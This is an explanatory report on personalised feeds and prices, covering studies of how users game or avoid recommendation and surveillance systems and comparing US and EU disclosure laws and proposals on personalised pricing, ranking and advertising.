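Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player similar to Spotify to test whether people change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm shows them later. The final sample was 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player picked songs at random regardless of what people did, so the groups of listeners differed only in what the researchers had told them.

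At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would analyse their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general public. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave the rest no information about how it learned.

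People who thought the algorithm was tracking their likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 among people who thought it was tracking their listening time. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip three more within the first five seconds, and spend roughly a fifth less time on each song than people who expected none. They apparently gave up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm more about their tastes.

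Participants' wish to follow instructions can't easily explain all of these results. Those told that likes mattered may have taken this as a request to use the button. But people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons on about three fewer songs than people told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. Telling people to expect recommendations also had an effect, although that message didn't say which actions counted.

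The behaviour makes sense for anyone who cares about future recommendations as well as the current one. Suppose a viewer would get three points of enjoyment from a cat video, but thinks that watching it will put four more cat videos among her next ten. If each of those is worth two points less to her than the video it replaces, watching gains her three points now and loses her eight later, so she scrolls past a video she would have liked.

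In a survey after the experiment, some participants said they tried to help algorithms. One hated the Blink-182 song in the session but gave it a thumbs-up to get similar bands, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others tried to mislead algorithms or hide from them. Several withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of the same artist. One YouTube user liked videos they disliked, and left other videos playing in an empty room, to avoid being pigeonholed. Another kept several accounts so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations.

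Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of participants described behaviour of this kind on real platforms. The figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the written answers, and its count varied widely across ten attempts. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted some people to say yes.

A later survey gave higher figures. In May 2025, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata questioned 100 Americans for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026). Sixty-eight said they had deliberately interacted with something to get more of it in their own feed, and 62 said they had avoided interacting with something to get less of it. The participants came from a website where people take paid surveys, so the figures may overstate how common this is among people who spend less time online.

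Thirty-two of the 100 had tried to influence other people's feeds by interacting with content or avoiding it. Most of those who interacted wanted to promote creators or causes they supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a woman's fundraising video to get it shown to more people. Those who avoided content often wanted to stop harmful or political material from spreading, but two wanted to keep others from learning what they looked at.

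### Avoiding subjects that might attract attention

People who are training a feed want the algorithm to record what they do, but people who fear being watched may avoid a subject altogether. The best-known studies of this chilling effect concern government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, which described how the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from major technology companies.

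*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 revelations. The articles covered subjects from a government list of terrorism-related keywords, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines at June 2013.

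Views dropped by more than 30% at that point. Without the article on Hamas, which had drawn much of the traffic during two conflicts in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. Penney then compared the 30 articles that a panel of raters had found most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects.

| Articles | Drop in views at June 2013 |
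|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | 26% |
| Domestic security | 19% (not statistically significant) |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% (not statistically significant) |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Subtracting Wikipedia's general drop leaves a drop of about 11 percentage points for the sensitive articles and four for those on domestic security. Fear may not explain all of this gap, because news about the NSA could have sent extra readers to articles on security agencies, making the drop for the terrorism articles look larger by comparison.

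The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) adds that the article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Penney's total for Wikipedia as a whole included all platforms, so some of the long decline may reflect readers switching devices. But that gradual shift can't explain a sudden drop in one month, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

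*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, covers 282 Google search terms in 11 countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each judged how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble. After the Snowden revelations, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10% for terms they associated with trouble from the US government. The fall for terms that might cause trouble with a friend was smaller and occurred mainly outside the United States.

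The estimates have varied. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described an earlier version of the research as finding a small change in the United States and none in other countries, and Penney puts the fall at 5%. Google's index measures each term's share of all searches, so it can fall even when nobody is avoiding the term. If a term keeps getting 100 searches a day while total searches grow from 1 million to 1.1 million, its index falls by 9%. Marthews and Tucker included popular, neutral terms for comparison, which should remove much of this problem.

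Neither study could compare people who knew about the surveillance with people who didn't, because the news reached everyone at once. Some people may also have moved their searches elsewhere instead of giving them up. DuckDuckGo's traffic was only 0.4% of Google's by the end of 2013, but sensitive searches are probably such a small share of all searches that a few people switching could explain part of the fall.

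These readers feared the state, and people may react less strongly to tracking by a shop. The problem is more personal with AI assistants, because people tell them things they would never type into a shop's search box. The evidence on self-censorship with assistants comes largely from interviews and diaries, which can explain why people hold back but not how many do.

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes people who shared an AI account. Some avoided subjects or asked less intimate questions because another user might read them, while others left polished questions in the history to look competent. Some were more self-conscious with friends and siblings than with strangers who shared the account. They worried mainly about people they knew and little about the AI company.

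Being recorded can inhibit people even when nobody in particular is reading the record. In *I, Robot?* (2025), the user of an AI speech aid kept a diary while the device logged what they said. Within two weeks they noticed they were avoiding words and tones they normally used, including in late-night talks with a close friend.

A privacy tool can make people more careful too. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers added a privacy panel to a chatbot, and seven participants said it made them more cautious about what they shared. One had begun removing or faking private details before sending prompts. The participants were talking to the researchers who had built the panel, so they may have exaggerated, and their caution might not last.

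### The feeling of being watched

People can feel watched without knowing what a company has recorded. Dong (Daisy) Zhang studied this feeling, known as perceived surveillance, through interviews, surveys and experiments for a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam. Most participants thought companies were the main watchers, and many said, almost word for word, "They know everything about me".

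Zhang found that the feeling of being watched grows stronger when an advert uses very sensitive information, when a company combines several types of data, or when a prediction seems too accurate. People then react badly to the brand and the platform as well as to the advert. Younger and highly educated people are more likely to feel watched, as are people inclined to believe in conspiracies. People in this last group are also more likely to think that their phones are listening.

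The feeling of being watched is a poor guide to how much data a device collects. Social media and web browsers provoke it most, and smart watches and smart home devices least, although a watch may record its owner's pulse all night. This is probably because feeds and browsers show people adverts that reveal what a company has inferred about them, while a watch mostly shows its owner their own measurements. If so, covert personalised pricing would rarely make anyone feel watched, because a personalised price looks like any other.

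Some people change their privacy settings when they think they are being tracked. Many others become resigned because they don't believe they can protect their privacy, however much they care about it. They may keep using a service exactly as before, and a company that looked only at their behaviour could mistake this for approval.

Giving people some control over their data can have the opposite effect to making them feel watched. Tucker's *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (2014) reports a field experiment with adverts on a social network. Halfway through, the network gave users more control over their personal information. Users then became nearly twice as likely to click on adverts whose wording drew on their personal details, but no more likely to click on other adverts.

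The new controls did not change how advertisers could use the data, so people apparently became more comfortable with personalised adverts because they felt in control. The same feeling may partly explain why fewer people left the European Commission's mock shop when it gave them a button for clearing their cookies. In the Commission's consumer survey, 62% said they would be more positive about personalisation if they could easily refuse it. A company could therefore gain from offering controls that reassure people but do little to reduce the use of their data.

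### How people defend themselves

People are much more likely to worry about personalisation than to protect themselves with technical tools. Fewer than 10% of the European Commission's survey respondents had no concerns about targeted adverts, and the same was true of personalised rankings and prices. But 60% had never used or did not know about tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address from websites, or the Tor browser, which sends traffic through a chain of other computers. Most of the rest used them only sometimes or rarely.

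The 60% combines people who had never heard of these tools with people who had chosen not to use them, so it doesn't measure resignation. Some may have thought a VPN was too much trouble for a small purchase. Others may have wanted an easier option, such as refusing cookies, but only 41% of respondents said all or most websites allowed this. Cookie banners have become much more familiar since the survey.

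Publicity can bring in new users, though not all of them stay. According to Marthews and Tucker, Tor had fewer than a million daily users before the summer of 2013 and more than five million at its peak that year. By early 2014 it had two or three million.

Simpler methods may be more common. Many of Cen and colleagues' participants mentioned using private browsing, often to keep an embarrassing search from producing adverts later, but the researchers didn't count how many used each method. Neither a private window nor clearing cookies stops a website from identifying a device by its combination of settings, a technique called fingerprinting. A VPN doesn't hide a shopper's identity from a shop once she signs in to her account.

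Some chatbots offer a similar option. Seven of the 20 popular services listed in *Tracking Conversations* (2026), including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have private or temporary chats on their websites. Providers present these chats as more private, for example by saying that the conversations aren't kept. If a temporary chat also leaves out the data an assistant has stored about a user, she could use it to test whether that data changes the answers.

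Most of these defences limit what a company learns about the user, but they don't reveal how it treats anyone else. To find that out, she has to compare her screen with another person's.

### Why clicks are not plain preferences

Companies usually treat a click or a like as a sign of what someone wants, but this can be misleading. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, a company that used participants' likes and dislikes to measure their feelings would have wrongly concluded that one group cared much more about the music.

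The same mistake could lead a company to adopt a worse algorithm. If users press "like" more often after a change, they may be enjoying the new recommendations or working harder to correct them. Cen and colleagues argue that the company can't tell which from the count alone.

Errors that cancel out in the total can still distort individual profiles. Suppose 50 of 100 listeners enjoy a song. Ten of them don't press "like" because they want to avoid hearing more of the same, while ten who dislike the song press "like" to get similar bands. If everyone else responds truthfully, the song receives 50 likes, so its popularity looks right, but the company is wrong about 20 listeners.

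People who avoid a subject cause a different kind of error in their profiles. If someone worried about her health stops searching for her symptoms, her profile may show no interest in medicine. In Porat's gift card experiment, some participants refused a price they were willing to pay because they hoped for a lower one, so the algorithm would have underestimated what the card was worth to them.

A recommendation system's errors about users' tastes may outlast the behaviour that caused them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to moderate content. The recommendation system learned from what users did during the campaign and changed the mix of content in their feeds, and users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. If people click differently for a week after reading about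 tracking, a system could similarly treat a brief reaction as a lasting taste.

One person's clicks can also change another person's recommendations, because many systems predict what someone will like from the behaviour of similar users. Fedorova and colleagues used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their shelves. The additions made these readers' shelves a poor record of their own tastes, but significantly improved recommendations for fans of those titles and barely affected the system's overall accuracy.

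Like companies, researchers who use clicks to judge whether a personalised feed gives people what they want may mistake clicks meant to change the feed for signs of satisfaction with it. Asking people what they want before showing them any recommendations would help, as long as they don't expect their answers to affect what they see next.

People who train their feeds understand that their behaviour affects what they see there, but they may not apply this to anything else. A listener who protects her Spotify recommendations may still assume that her neighbour sees the same price for milk as she does. Of Fedorova and colleagues' 100 respondents, 92 thought their behaviour affected their own recommendations, but only 57 thought it affected other people's. Even someone who likes a video to help it spread may believe that everybody sees the same popularity chart.

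People learn even less about what others see from knowing about surveillance. A reader who avoided Wikipedia's article on dirty bombs in 2013 because the NSA might be watching could also have believed, correctly, that everyone else would see the same article.

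## What disclosure laws require

Most people can't find out for themselves whether others see the same price or ranking, so lawmakers in the United States and the European Union require companies to disclose some kinds of personalisation. These laws usually apply when a company uses personal data, and they rarely require the company to say that other people may see something different.

### The FTC's argument from deception

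The FTC's draft policy statement of 19 August 2026 is the proposal that relies most directly on users' belief that everyone sees the same thing. The agency thinks a company is probably breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act if it secretly personalises a price that shoppers reasonably expect not to depend on their personal data. Section 5 prohibits deceptive and unfair practices, and the agency argues that hidden personalised prices can be either.

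A practice is deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead someone acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that is material, meaning it is likely to affect what the person does.

In one of the FTC's hypothetical cases, a ride company charges a passenger more because its data show that she has no competitor's app on her phone. If the company advertises this as its standard fare, it has made a false representation. If it just displays the fare, it has failed to disclose that the fare is based on her data, which misleads her if she assumes that anyone making the same trip at that moment would pay the same. Her assumption is reasonable if she knows that fares depend on distance and demand. The omission is material because she could have installed a competitor's app and compared fares if she had known.

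Surveys don't show how many people assume that others see what they see, but the FTC may not need to prove that most do. Under its long-standing policy on deception, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Price notices had a weak effect in experiments, but few participants noticed them, so this result doesn't show that the information is immaterial.

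The deception argument could weaken as people learn more. If news reports and labels persuade most shoppers that online prices depend on personal data, a company that says nothing will no longer be misleading them about that.

### The argument from unfairness

The FTC's second argument depends less on what shoppers believe. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

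The FTC says that a higher personalised price may itself be a substantial injury. The agency's general policy on unfairness also counts small harms to large numbers of people as substantial. If a grocer overcharged each of two million customers five cents a week for milk, together they would lose $100,000 a week.

Customers may be unable to avoid the higher price if the company hides how it sets prices. Even customers who suspect every price they see won't know which behaviour to change, and they can't correct a mistake in data they have never heard about.

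The FTC argues that companies may be able to provide any benefits of personalised pricing without concealing it. This lets the agency compare hidden personalised prices with disclosed ones, so it doesn't have to prove that personalised pricing is worse than charging everyone the same price. The FTC says the limited research on personalised pricing suggests that some consumers gain while others lose.

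The last step is open to challenge. If a shop stops offering personal discounts to avoid labelling them, some customers lose those discounts because of the disclosure rule. In Groh and von Wangenheim's model, buyers who understand personalised pricing also search less, which weakens competition.

### What the FTC wants companies to disclose

The FTC wants a clear and conspicuous notice that states that the company personalised the price, on what basis, and with what types of data. For example, a shop might say that it based the price on an estimate of what the customer is willing to pay, drawn from her earlier purchases through the same account. The FTC thinks this notice would probably be enough to correct the expectation of a standard price, if it were accurate and complete.

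A customer who read this would know more about how the shop set her price than the participants in Dublin and Santiago did, because the retailer never told them which data it had used or how. She could tell which purchases had affected the price, and might try shopping without signing in. But the shop wouldn't have to tell her whether she was paying more or less than other people.

The FTC compares its proposal with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Under the Act, a lender that offers someone worse terms because of a credit report must tell them, and they can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The price disclosure would not give customers an equivalent right to see and correct the data, so a customer who thought the shop had confused her with someone richer might have to rely on its goodwill.

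The agency accepts that people don't expect uniform prices. Insurance premiums and the cost of credit have to reflect the buyer's risk, ride fares depend on local supply and demand, and shop prices can reflect regional taxes. In another hypothetical case, a retailer raises a price on its website when data show that the shopper is inside its store or car park. This price also depends on location, but the retailer is singling out a shopper who has already made the trip and charging them more than someone looking at the same page from home.

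The FTC gives no complete list of exempt markets, so a company could argue that its own customers expect personal prices. The draft also leaves out random price tests such as Instacart's, even though customers who believe everyone pays the same price are wrong during those tests too. A shop that told customers during such a test that everyone paid the same could still be breaking the ordinary rules on deception.

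The FTC's policy statement on personalised pricing would bind neither the agency nor companies, and the FTC would have to prove a breach of an existing law in each case. Consumer Reports' *Is That Price Personalized?* therefore overstates the statement's legal effect in its summary, "FTC says companies have to disclose personalized pricing". The FTC also says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright.

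The statement still appears to be a proposal. Trade and consumer groups sent comments in September, and in October the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices, so the agency is still gathering basic facts about the practice.

### State labels and bans

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act is narrower than the FTC's proposal but is already binding. It applies when a business uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price that it shows to that consumer in New York. The business must display the state's one-sentence label clearly and conspicuously with the price. Personal data means any data that could reasonably identify a particular consumer or device, directly or indirectly.

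The duty doesn't depend on what shoppers expect, and it generally covers discounts as well as increases. The Act exempts insurers, many financial companies and some discounts for existing subscribers. It also exempts ride companies that use a passenger's location only to calculate a fare from distance and time. Uber displays the label, so it presumably uses location or other data for more than that.

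Each violation of New York's law can cost a company up to $1,000. A company could comply with the law and still fall short of the FTC's proposal, because the required label doesn't mention the basis for the price or the types of data used.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued to block the law. It argued that the state was forcing shops to display a misleading and ominous message, even though many use algorithms to offer discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, finding that the state could require businesses to make this kind of factual statement.

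Some lawmakers now prefer restricting personalised pricing to requiring labels that disclose it. Maryland and New Jersey have limited the practice for groceries, and New York may replace its labelling requirement with a ban. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026), personalised pricing remains a priority for regulators and legislatures across the country.

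A ban protects people who never read notices. It also makes people more likely to be right when they assume that a neighbour looking at the same milk sees the same price. The two could still see different prices in a random test, unless the ban covers those tests too.

The effect of a ban on personalised pricing depends largely on whether it covers discounts. WilmerHale, a law firm, includes special offers and promotions in its definition of personalised pricing. By that definition, a baby food coupon that a shop sends only to new parents is a personalised price. A legislature that banned only personalised increases would have to decide what counts as the normal price.

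### The European notice about prices

Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers that personalise a price through automated decision-making to tell the consumer so before she agrees to buy. The notice must be clear and comprehensible, but the seller doesn't have to say which data it used or whether the price is higher than usual. The rule doesn't apply to dynamic pricing unless the seller also personalises the price.

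The directive excludes most passenger transport, including flights, from this duty, so travellers can't rely on this notice to find out whether an airline has raised a fare just for them.

National regulators have enforced the rule at least once. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) reports that a network of European consumer authorities found Tinder in breach in March 2024 because it had not told users that it personalised prices by automated means. Tinder agreed to tell users when it did this, including when it gave discounts to people who had shown little interest at the standard price. A user who had been keen from the start might learn from such a notice that hesitating can lead to a discount.

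Under the newer Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lenders must similarly tell people when a personalised offer relies on automated processing of their data. European law also bans unfair commercial practices in general, including misleading omissions and the exploitation of a serious misfortune. A hotel that secretly charged a guest more because she was going to a funeral might therefore break this ban as well as the duty to give a price notice.

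### European rules on rankings and profiles

Marketplaces and comparison sites must explain the main factors that determine the order of search results, and how much weight these factors have. The explanation must be easy to reach from the results page. The rule covers sites that let people search the products of several sellers, so a shop that sells only its own stock doesn't have to explain how it orders its results.

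The Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to describe in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing those factors. If personal data is one of the factors, a careful reader could infer that other people see something different. However, few people read terms and conditions, and one general description covers every user and item.

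Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Users can learn more about what personalisation does from this option than from a description. A viewer can switch off profiling, see which videos disappear, and conclude that her profile probably put them there. She still won't know what her friends see, because they may have left profiling on.

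The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has stricter rules for decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The company must disclose that it makes such decisions, explain the logic and describe the likely consequences. People can also object to profiling for direct marketing at any time.

Most personalised shopping probably doesn't meet this threshold. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a personal price could have a significant effect if it is high enough to effectively prevent someone from buying certain goods or services. Charging one customer £3 more for a kettle is unlikely to qualify.

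When the rule does apply, the explanation can be quite specific. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had turned down because of an automated credit assessment. The court said it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a shop explained its prices this way, a customer might learn that she would have paid £4 less if she had not bought from it last month. This would tell her more than New York's label does, without revealing what anyone else paid.

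### Adverts that others can look up

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to label each advert as an advert, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and give users easy access to the main reasons they are seeing it. Platforms may not use profiling to target adverts on the basis of sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, or to target people they are reasonably certain are minors.

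Pressure under the Act has already led LinkedIn to change its ad targeting. Campaigners complained that the site let advertisers target people by the groups they had joined there, which can reveal their political views, for example. The European Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and in June 2024 the company announced that it had removed this option in the EU, as Osborne Clarke reports.

The largest platforms must also keep a public archive of the adverts they show, including which groups each advertiser meant to reach. This requirement comes closest to undoing what Milano and colleagues call epistemic fragmentation. A teacher who would never receive an advert aimed at insecure teenagers can search for it. The archive lets the people most likely to object to an advert find it, though it doesn't correct anyone's beliefs while they are looking at the advert. No European law requires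 a similar archive of personalised prices.

Political adverts have had their own regulation since October 2025. Each must carry a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and discloses any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and gave separate, explicit consent to its use for political adverts. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data.

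The regulation also provides for a public archive of political adverts. If a party promised lower fuel duty to drivers and higher fuel duty to cyclists, a driver wouldn't learn about the second promise from the label on the first advert, but a journalist could find both adverts in the archive. Google and Meta chose to stop carrying political adverts in the EU rather than comply, which means many voters there will now see fewer of them.

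### The AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned companies from using AI with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans them from using AI to exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Both bans apply only if the AI substantially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

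Ordinary covert personalisation would often not meet this standard. An assistant that steers someone towards running shoes that cost €20 more may influence her without her knowledge, but she would struggle to show significant harm. An assistant that talked a heavily indebted user into another loan would be a much more likely target.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required AI systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is already obvious. This requirement would have mattered to the Reddit users who thought they were arguing with a trauma survivor. But a chatbot can comply and still base its advice on a user's past conversations without saying so. The user would know she was talking to a machine but could assume it gave everyone the same answer.

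### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would ban some personalisation outright. The Act would replace the general directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices and add new rules for digital markets.

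Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this largely extends the existing rules for platforms to other businesses, so a toy shop that sends its own targeted adverts would face much the same limits as a social network.

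Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Companies would not have to process extra data to find out whether a customer is either, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says makes the bans narrower than headlines suggest.

The rule about extra data protects privacy, since shops would otherwise have a reason to check everyone's age and finances. But it could also reward companies for not examining their own pricing closely. Suppose a shop's software learns that people who browse late at night and keep returning to the same product will pay 10% more. Many of them may be in distress, and the software may be charging them more because of it. If the shop never labels anyone as distressed, it could argue that it didn't know they were.

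How much protection adults get depends on who counts as vulnerable. The proposal refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair judgement. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, but leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well against personalised prices.

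In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, takes a broader view of vulnerability. She argues that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The proposal's test might cover a recently bereaved hotel guest, but probably not a tired parent buying a pushchair at midnight.

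In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include one, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. A gambling company could therefore target an adult who has just lost money without breaking Article 12, as long as it used no sensitive data. A regulator could still try to show that this was an unfair practice under the general rules, but it would have to prove more than under a specific ban.

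Articles 12 and 13 restrict what companies may do but appear to add no new notice for adults who aren't vulnerable, who would still rely on the price notice in the Consumer Rights Directive. The Commission also proposed a directive to simplify consumer law, which would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) lists simpler information requirements for repeat purchases inside apps and clearer rules on cancelling digital subscriptions, and mentions no change to the price notice. However, the notice is part of the information sellers must give before a purchase, so the change for repeat purchases could affect it in games and other apps.

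The Digital Fairness Act would give people more information about some dynamic prices than they now get about personalised prices, where they learn only that the price is personalised. Ticket sellers for cultural and sports events would have to show people in a virtual queue the current price and the highest possible price, according to EUbusiness.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text. The new rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect, and the Commission could then investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

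### How the duties compare

| Law or proposal | What triggers it | What the company must disclose | Does this tell people that others may see something different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC draft statement (not binding) | A personalised price where shoppers reasonably expect a standard one | That the price is personalised, the basis and the types of data | By implication |
| New York's label | An algorithm sets a price using the consumer's personal data | One fixed sentence | By implication, for readers who work it out |
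| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Automated personalisation of a price in most online sales | That the price is personalised | By implication |
| EU rules on search rankings | A search of several sellers' products | The main ranking factors and their importance | Only if the factors include personal data |
| Digital Services Act, recommendations | A platform recommends or ranks content | The main factors and any options to change them | Only if the factors include personal data |
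| Digital Services Act, adverts | A platform shows an advert | The advertiser, who paid and the main reasons for showing it to this person | By implication; the largest platforms' archives also show other people's adverts |
| GDPR | A fully automated decision with a significant effect | That such decisions occur, their logic and likely consequences | No |
| EU political advertising rules | A political advert | The sponsor and any targeting, among other details | By implication; archives also show other adverts |
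| AI Act | A person interacts with an AI system | That it is AI | No |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed), Articles 12 and 13 | Certain adverts and prices based on profiling | Nothing, because these are bans | No |

None of these laws requires companies to tell customers, as one of the notices in Dublin and Santiago did, that their price may be higher or lower than other people's. A customer who reads that a shop "personalised" her price will often infer this. But she could also take the word as praise, as people do with "recommended for you", and assume she is getting a reward.

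### The case against more disclosure

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, has asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal, saying the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem warranting economy-wide enforcement policy" (MediaPost, *NetChoice To FTC*, 2026). The audits partly support this claim, since they found few personalised prices in ordinary online shops, and the FTC itself says nobody knows how common the practice is. But a lack of evidence is less reassuring when companies hold most of the data and outsiders can't see how they set prices.

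Companies also argue that disclosure rules could deprive customers of discounts. In EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), SMEunited, which represents small businesses in Europe, says the new and overlapping requirements would create compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Suppose a small shop earns an extra £3,000 a year by sending vouchers to customers who haven't bought anything for a while. If legal advice and changes to its website cost £4,000 a year, it will stop sending the vouchers. A large competitor that earns £3 million from vouchers can easily afford the same bill, so the rule could hurt small shops more.

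A law could reduce this problem by exempting vouchers that anyone can get by meeting a published condition. Customers would know how to qualify, and the shop wouldn't need to profile them.

Osborne Clarke argued in 2025 that some of the EU's existing rules were so new that nobody had yet enforced them, and that the Commission could wait to see whether they worked. It also suggested that more transparency and a right to opt out might protect people well enough without taking away personalisation they find useful. The price notice has applied since 2022, so it is not too new to judge, but regulators may have learned little about it from so few cases.

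Customers also have less attention to give each notice when they see many of them. Suppose a customer sees 40 labelled prices a month, and two of them are each £1 higher because of her data. If checking a price takes half a minute, checking them all would take 20 minutes and save her £2, so she may sensibly ignore the labels. If shops had to label increases differently from discounts, she could check just those two prices in a minute.

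### The case that disclosure is not enough

Consumer groups agree that a notice can leave customers with too much to do. Truth in Advertising, an American group that campaigns against misleading adverts, filed a comment with the FTC together with other consumer advocates and summed up its position in the title of its post about the comment, *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026). In *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urges the agency to limit harmful uses of personal data and give people meaningful control over how companies use it to set prices.

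These demands address a weakness in the FTC's reasoning. The agency assumes that an informed customer can avoid a higher price, but someone who needs a ride to hospital now may not be able to. Telling her that the fare reflects her medical emergency would be honest, but it wouldn't lower the fare. The FTC's draft doesn't settle whether the company could go on charging it, because the agency takes no position on whether a fully disclosed price can be unfair.

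Before the European Commission published its proposal, BEUC asked for protection against unfair personalisation and pricing. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that unfair digital practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of people's wasted time. Both figures cover many practices, including subscription traps and misleading designs, so neither isolates the cost of covert personalisation.

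Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the Digital Fairness Act leaves too much of the work to users. The main example is its treatment of features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Instead, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Yet 58% of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation wanted users to have to opt in.

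Companies cite cookie banners as evidence that people tire of notices. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that companies made cookie consent hard to get through, and that critics then used the public's frustration to argue for weaker privacy law. New York's label could cause similar frustration and a similar backlash if companies put it on nearly every price, regardless of how much the data affected that price.

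Making non-personalised offers the legal default would avoid some of this. A customer who never opened her settings would usually pay the same as others who hadn't, and would be right to assume so. But she would miss any discount the shop gave only to people who let it use their data. Before proposing the Act, the Commission considered giving consumers an explicit option to receive non-personalised offers, according to Osborne Clarke.

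## Whether consent to hidden tailoring can be informed

An explicit choice between tailored and untailored offers would make personalisation depend on the customer's agreement. Companies already ask for agreement of a kind, usually through a cookie banner, the notice in which a website's owner asks permission to store tracking files, or through terms that people accept when they open an account. One argument against relying on it has three premises and a conclusion:

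1. Consent is valid only if the person understands what she is agreeing to.
2. Someone who agrees to the collection of her data doesn't learn how what she sees later will differ from what others see.
3. That difference can matter to her decisions.
4. Consent to the collection of data is therefore not consent to its covert use.

For example, a woman clicks "accept" on a furniture shop's banner in March. In June the shop quotes her £240 for a desk it would have priced at £225 without her data. According to the argument, she agreed to let the shop remember her but not to pay the extra £15.

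### How much a person has to know

People validly agree to many things they don't understand. A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, as long as she knows what it will do to her and what the main risks are. The furniture buyer doesn't need to understand the shop's statistical model, but she does need to know that her data could raise her price. The patient's ignorance is also less risky because her anaesthetist has a duty to act in her interest. A shop has no such duty when it sets a price, and it earns more if the buyer pays more.

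General awareness of tailoring may sometimes be enough for informed consent. A newspaper's subscribers accept that editors choose the stories, without knowing which ones they will drop. In the Commission's 2018 survey, more people reported some understanding of targeted advertising than of personalised pricing, so accepting cookies is better evidence that someone expects tailored adverts than that she has accepted personalised prices. What a company does with the data also matters. A customer would probably expect a shop to list shoes in her size first, but not a hotel to charge her more because she has been bereaved.

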